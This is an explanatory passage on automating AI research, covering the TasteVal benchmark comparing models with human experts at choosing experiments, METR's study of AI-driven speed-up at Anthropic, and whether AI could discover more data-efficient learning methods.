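According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into research and engineering, where engineering includes writing code and overseeing training runs. Models are already good at much of the engineering, so the plan depends mainly on whether they can also do the research.

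*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight new problems, such as selecting pretraining data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model described each experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent carried it out in every attempt, so that the model's own programming skill wouldn't affect its score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

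Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, after several hours of paid reading. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

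The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Models are therefore getting much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their final results has kept doubling every 14.6 months. The multiplier measures only the computing that the experiments use, not the tokens the model generates while thinking or the trillions of tokens it learned from.

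The models had weaknesses as researchers. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Real research seldom comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

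To see whether the models had invented anything, a model with web access sorted 540 of their submissions into four groups:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe with different settings.
- *Composed* submissions combined several published methods.
- *Modified* submissions changed the structure of a published method.
- *Invented* submissions contained a component found nowhere in the literature.

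None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most successful attempts. Better attempts were more often composed or modified, so the models did more than adjust settings. The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none of those was invented either. Forty hours on one chip may be too short for invention, or the problems may not have required it. The test shows that models can beat experts at combining known ideas, but it can't show that experts are better at coming up with new ones.

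### Research inside Anthropic

METR studied real research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR figures on its training runs and computing, benchmark results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. METR compared the growth of the models' capabilities before and after October 2025 and concluded that the rate of growth on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the models gained as much in a year as they had in the previous two.

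METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI would account for an increase of about 80% of the former pace and everything else for 20%. People still ran the research and used the models mostly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

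Employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the figure could be compatible with an overall doubling of research speed. If AI makes 60% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. The remaining 40% might be time spent waiting for experiments to finish. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that, in an earlier period, engineering that was 1.6 times as fast made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

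Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish said publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding still carries more weight than a company's own statement, since METR reached its own conclusions and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to models from the companies it studies.

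Other companies describe AI's contribution differently. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's sudden fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In a Financial Times interview that Acento published in Spanish, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, credited its recent gains to AI systems that help improve themselves, but he gave no figures.

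### Whether a wasteful learner could find a better method

Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could start to arrive in large numbers as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models began solving open problems soon after their loss fell to about 0.76. He partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that a computer can check a proof in hours, but a new learning method has to be tested in experiments. He also notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and a system that has read the whole literature might find some of them.

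Those results in mathematics show that a model can learn very inefficiently and still answer questions that experts had long thought about. AI has also directly improved data efficiency slightly. Qiushi Engine, the AI system that carried out its own research, narrowly led BabyLM's 10-million-word track in September. This result is still far from an LLM that learns as much as a child does from the same number of words.

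Whether AI can reduce the inefficiency depends largely on whether a better method would show its advantage in small experiments. Byrnes expects the missing method to need very little computation, so researchers could test ideas quickly. AI systems could then run thousands of tests on single chips, the kind of work at which Opus 5.5 already beats experts. But the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew with the size of the model. If the missing idea works the same way, it may look unremarkable in a small test, and an AI researcher would need the same expensive training runs that limit people now.
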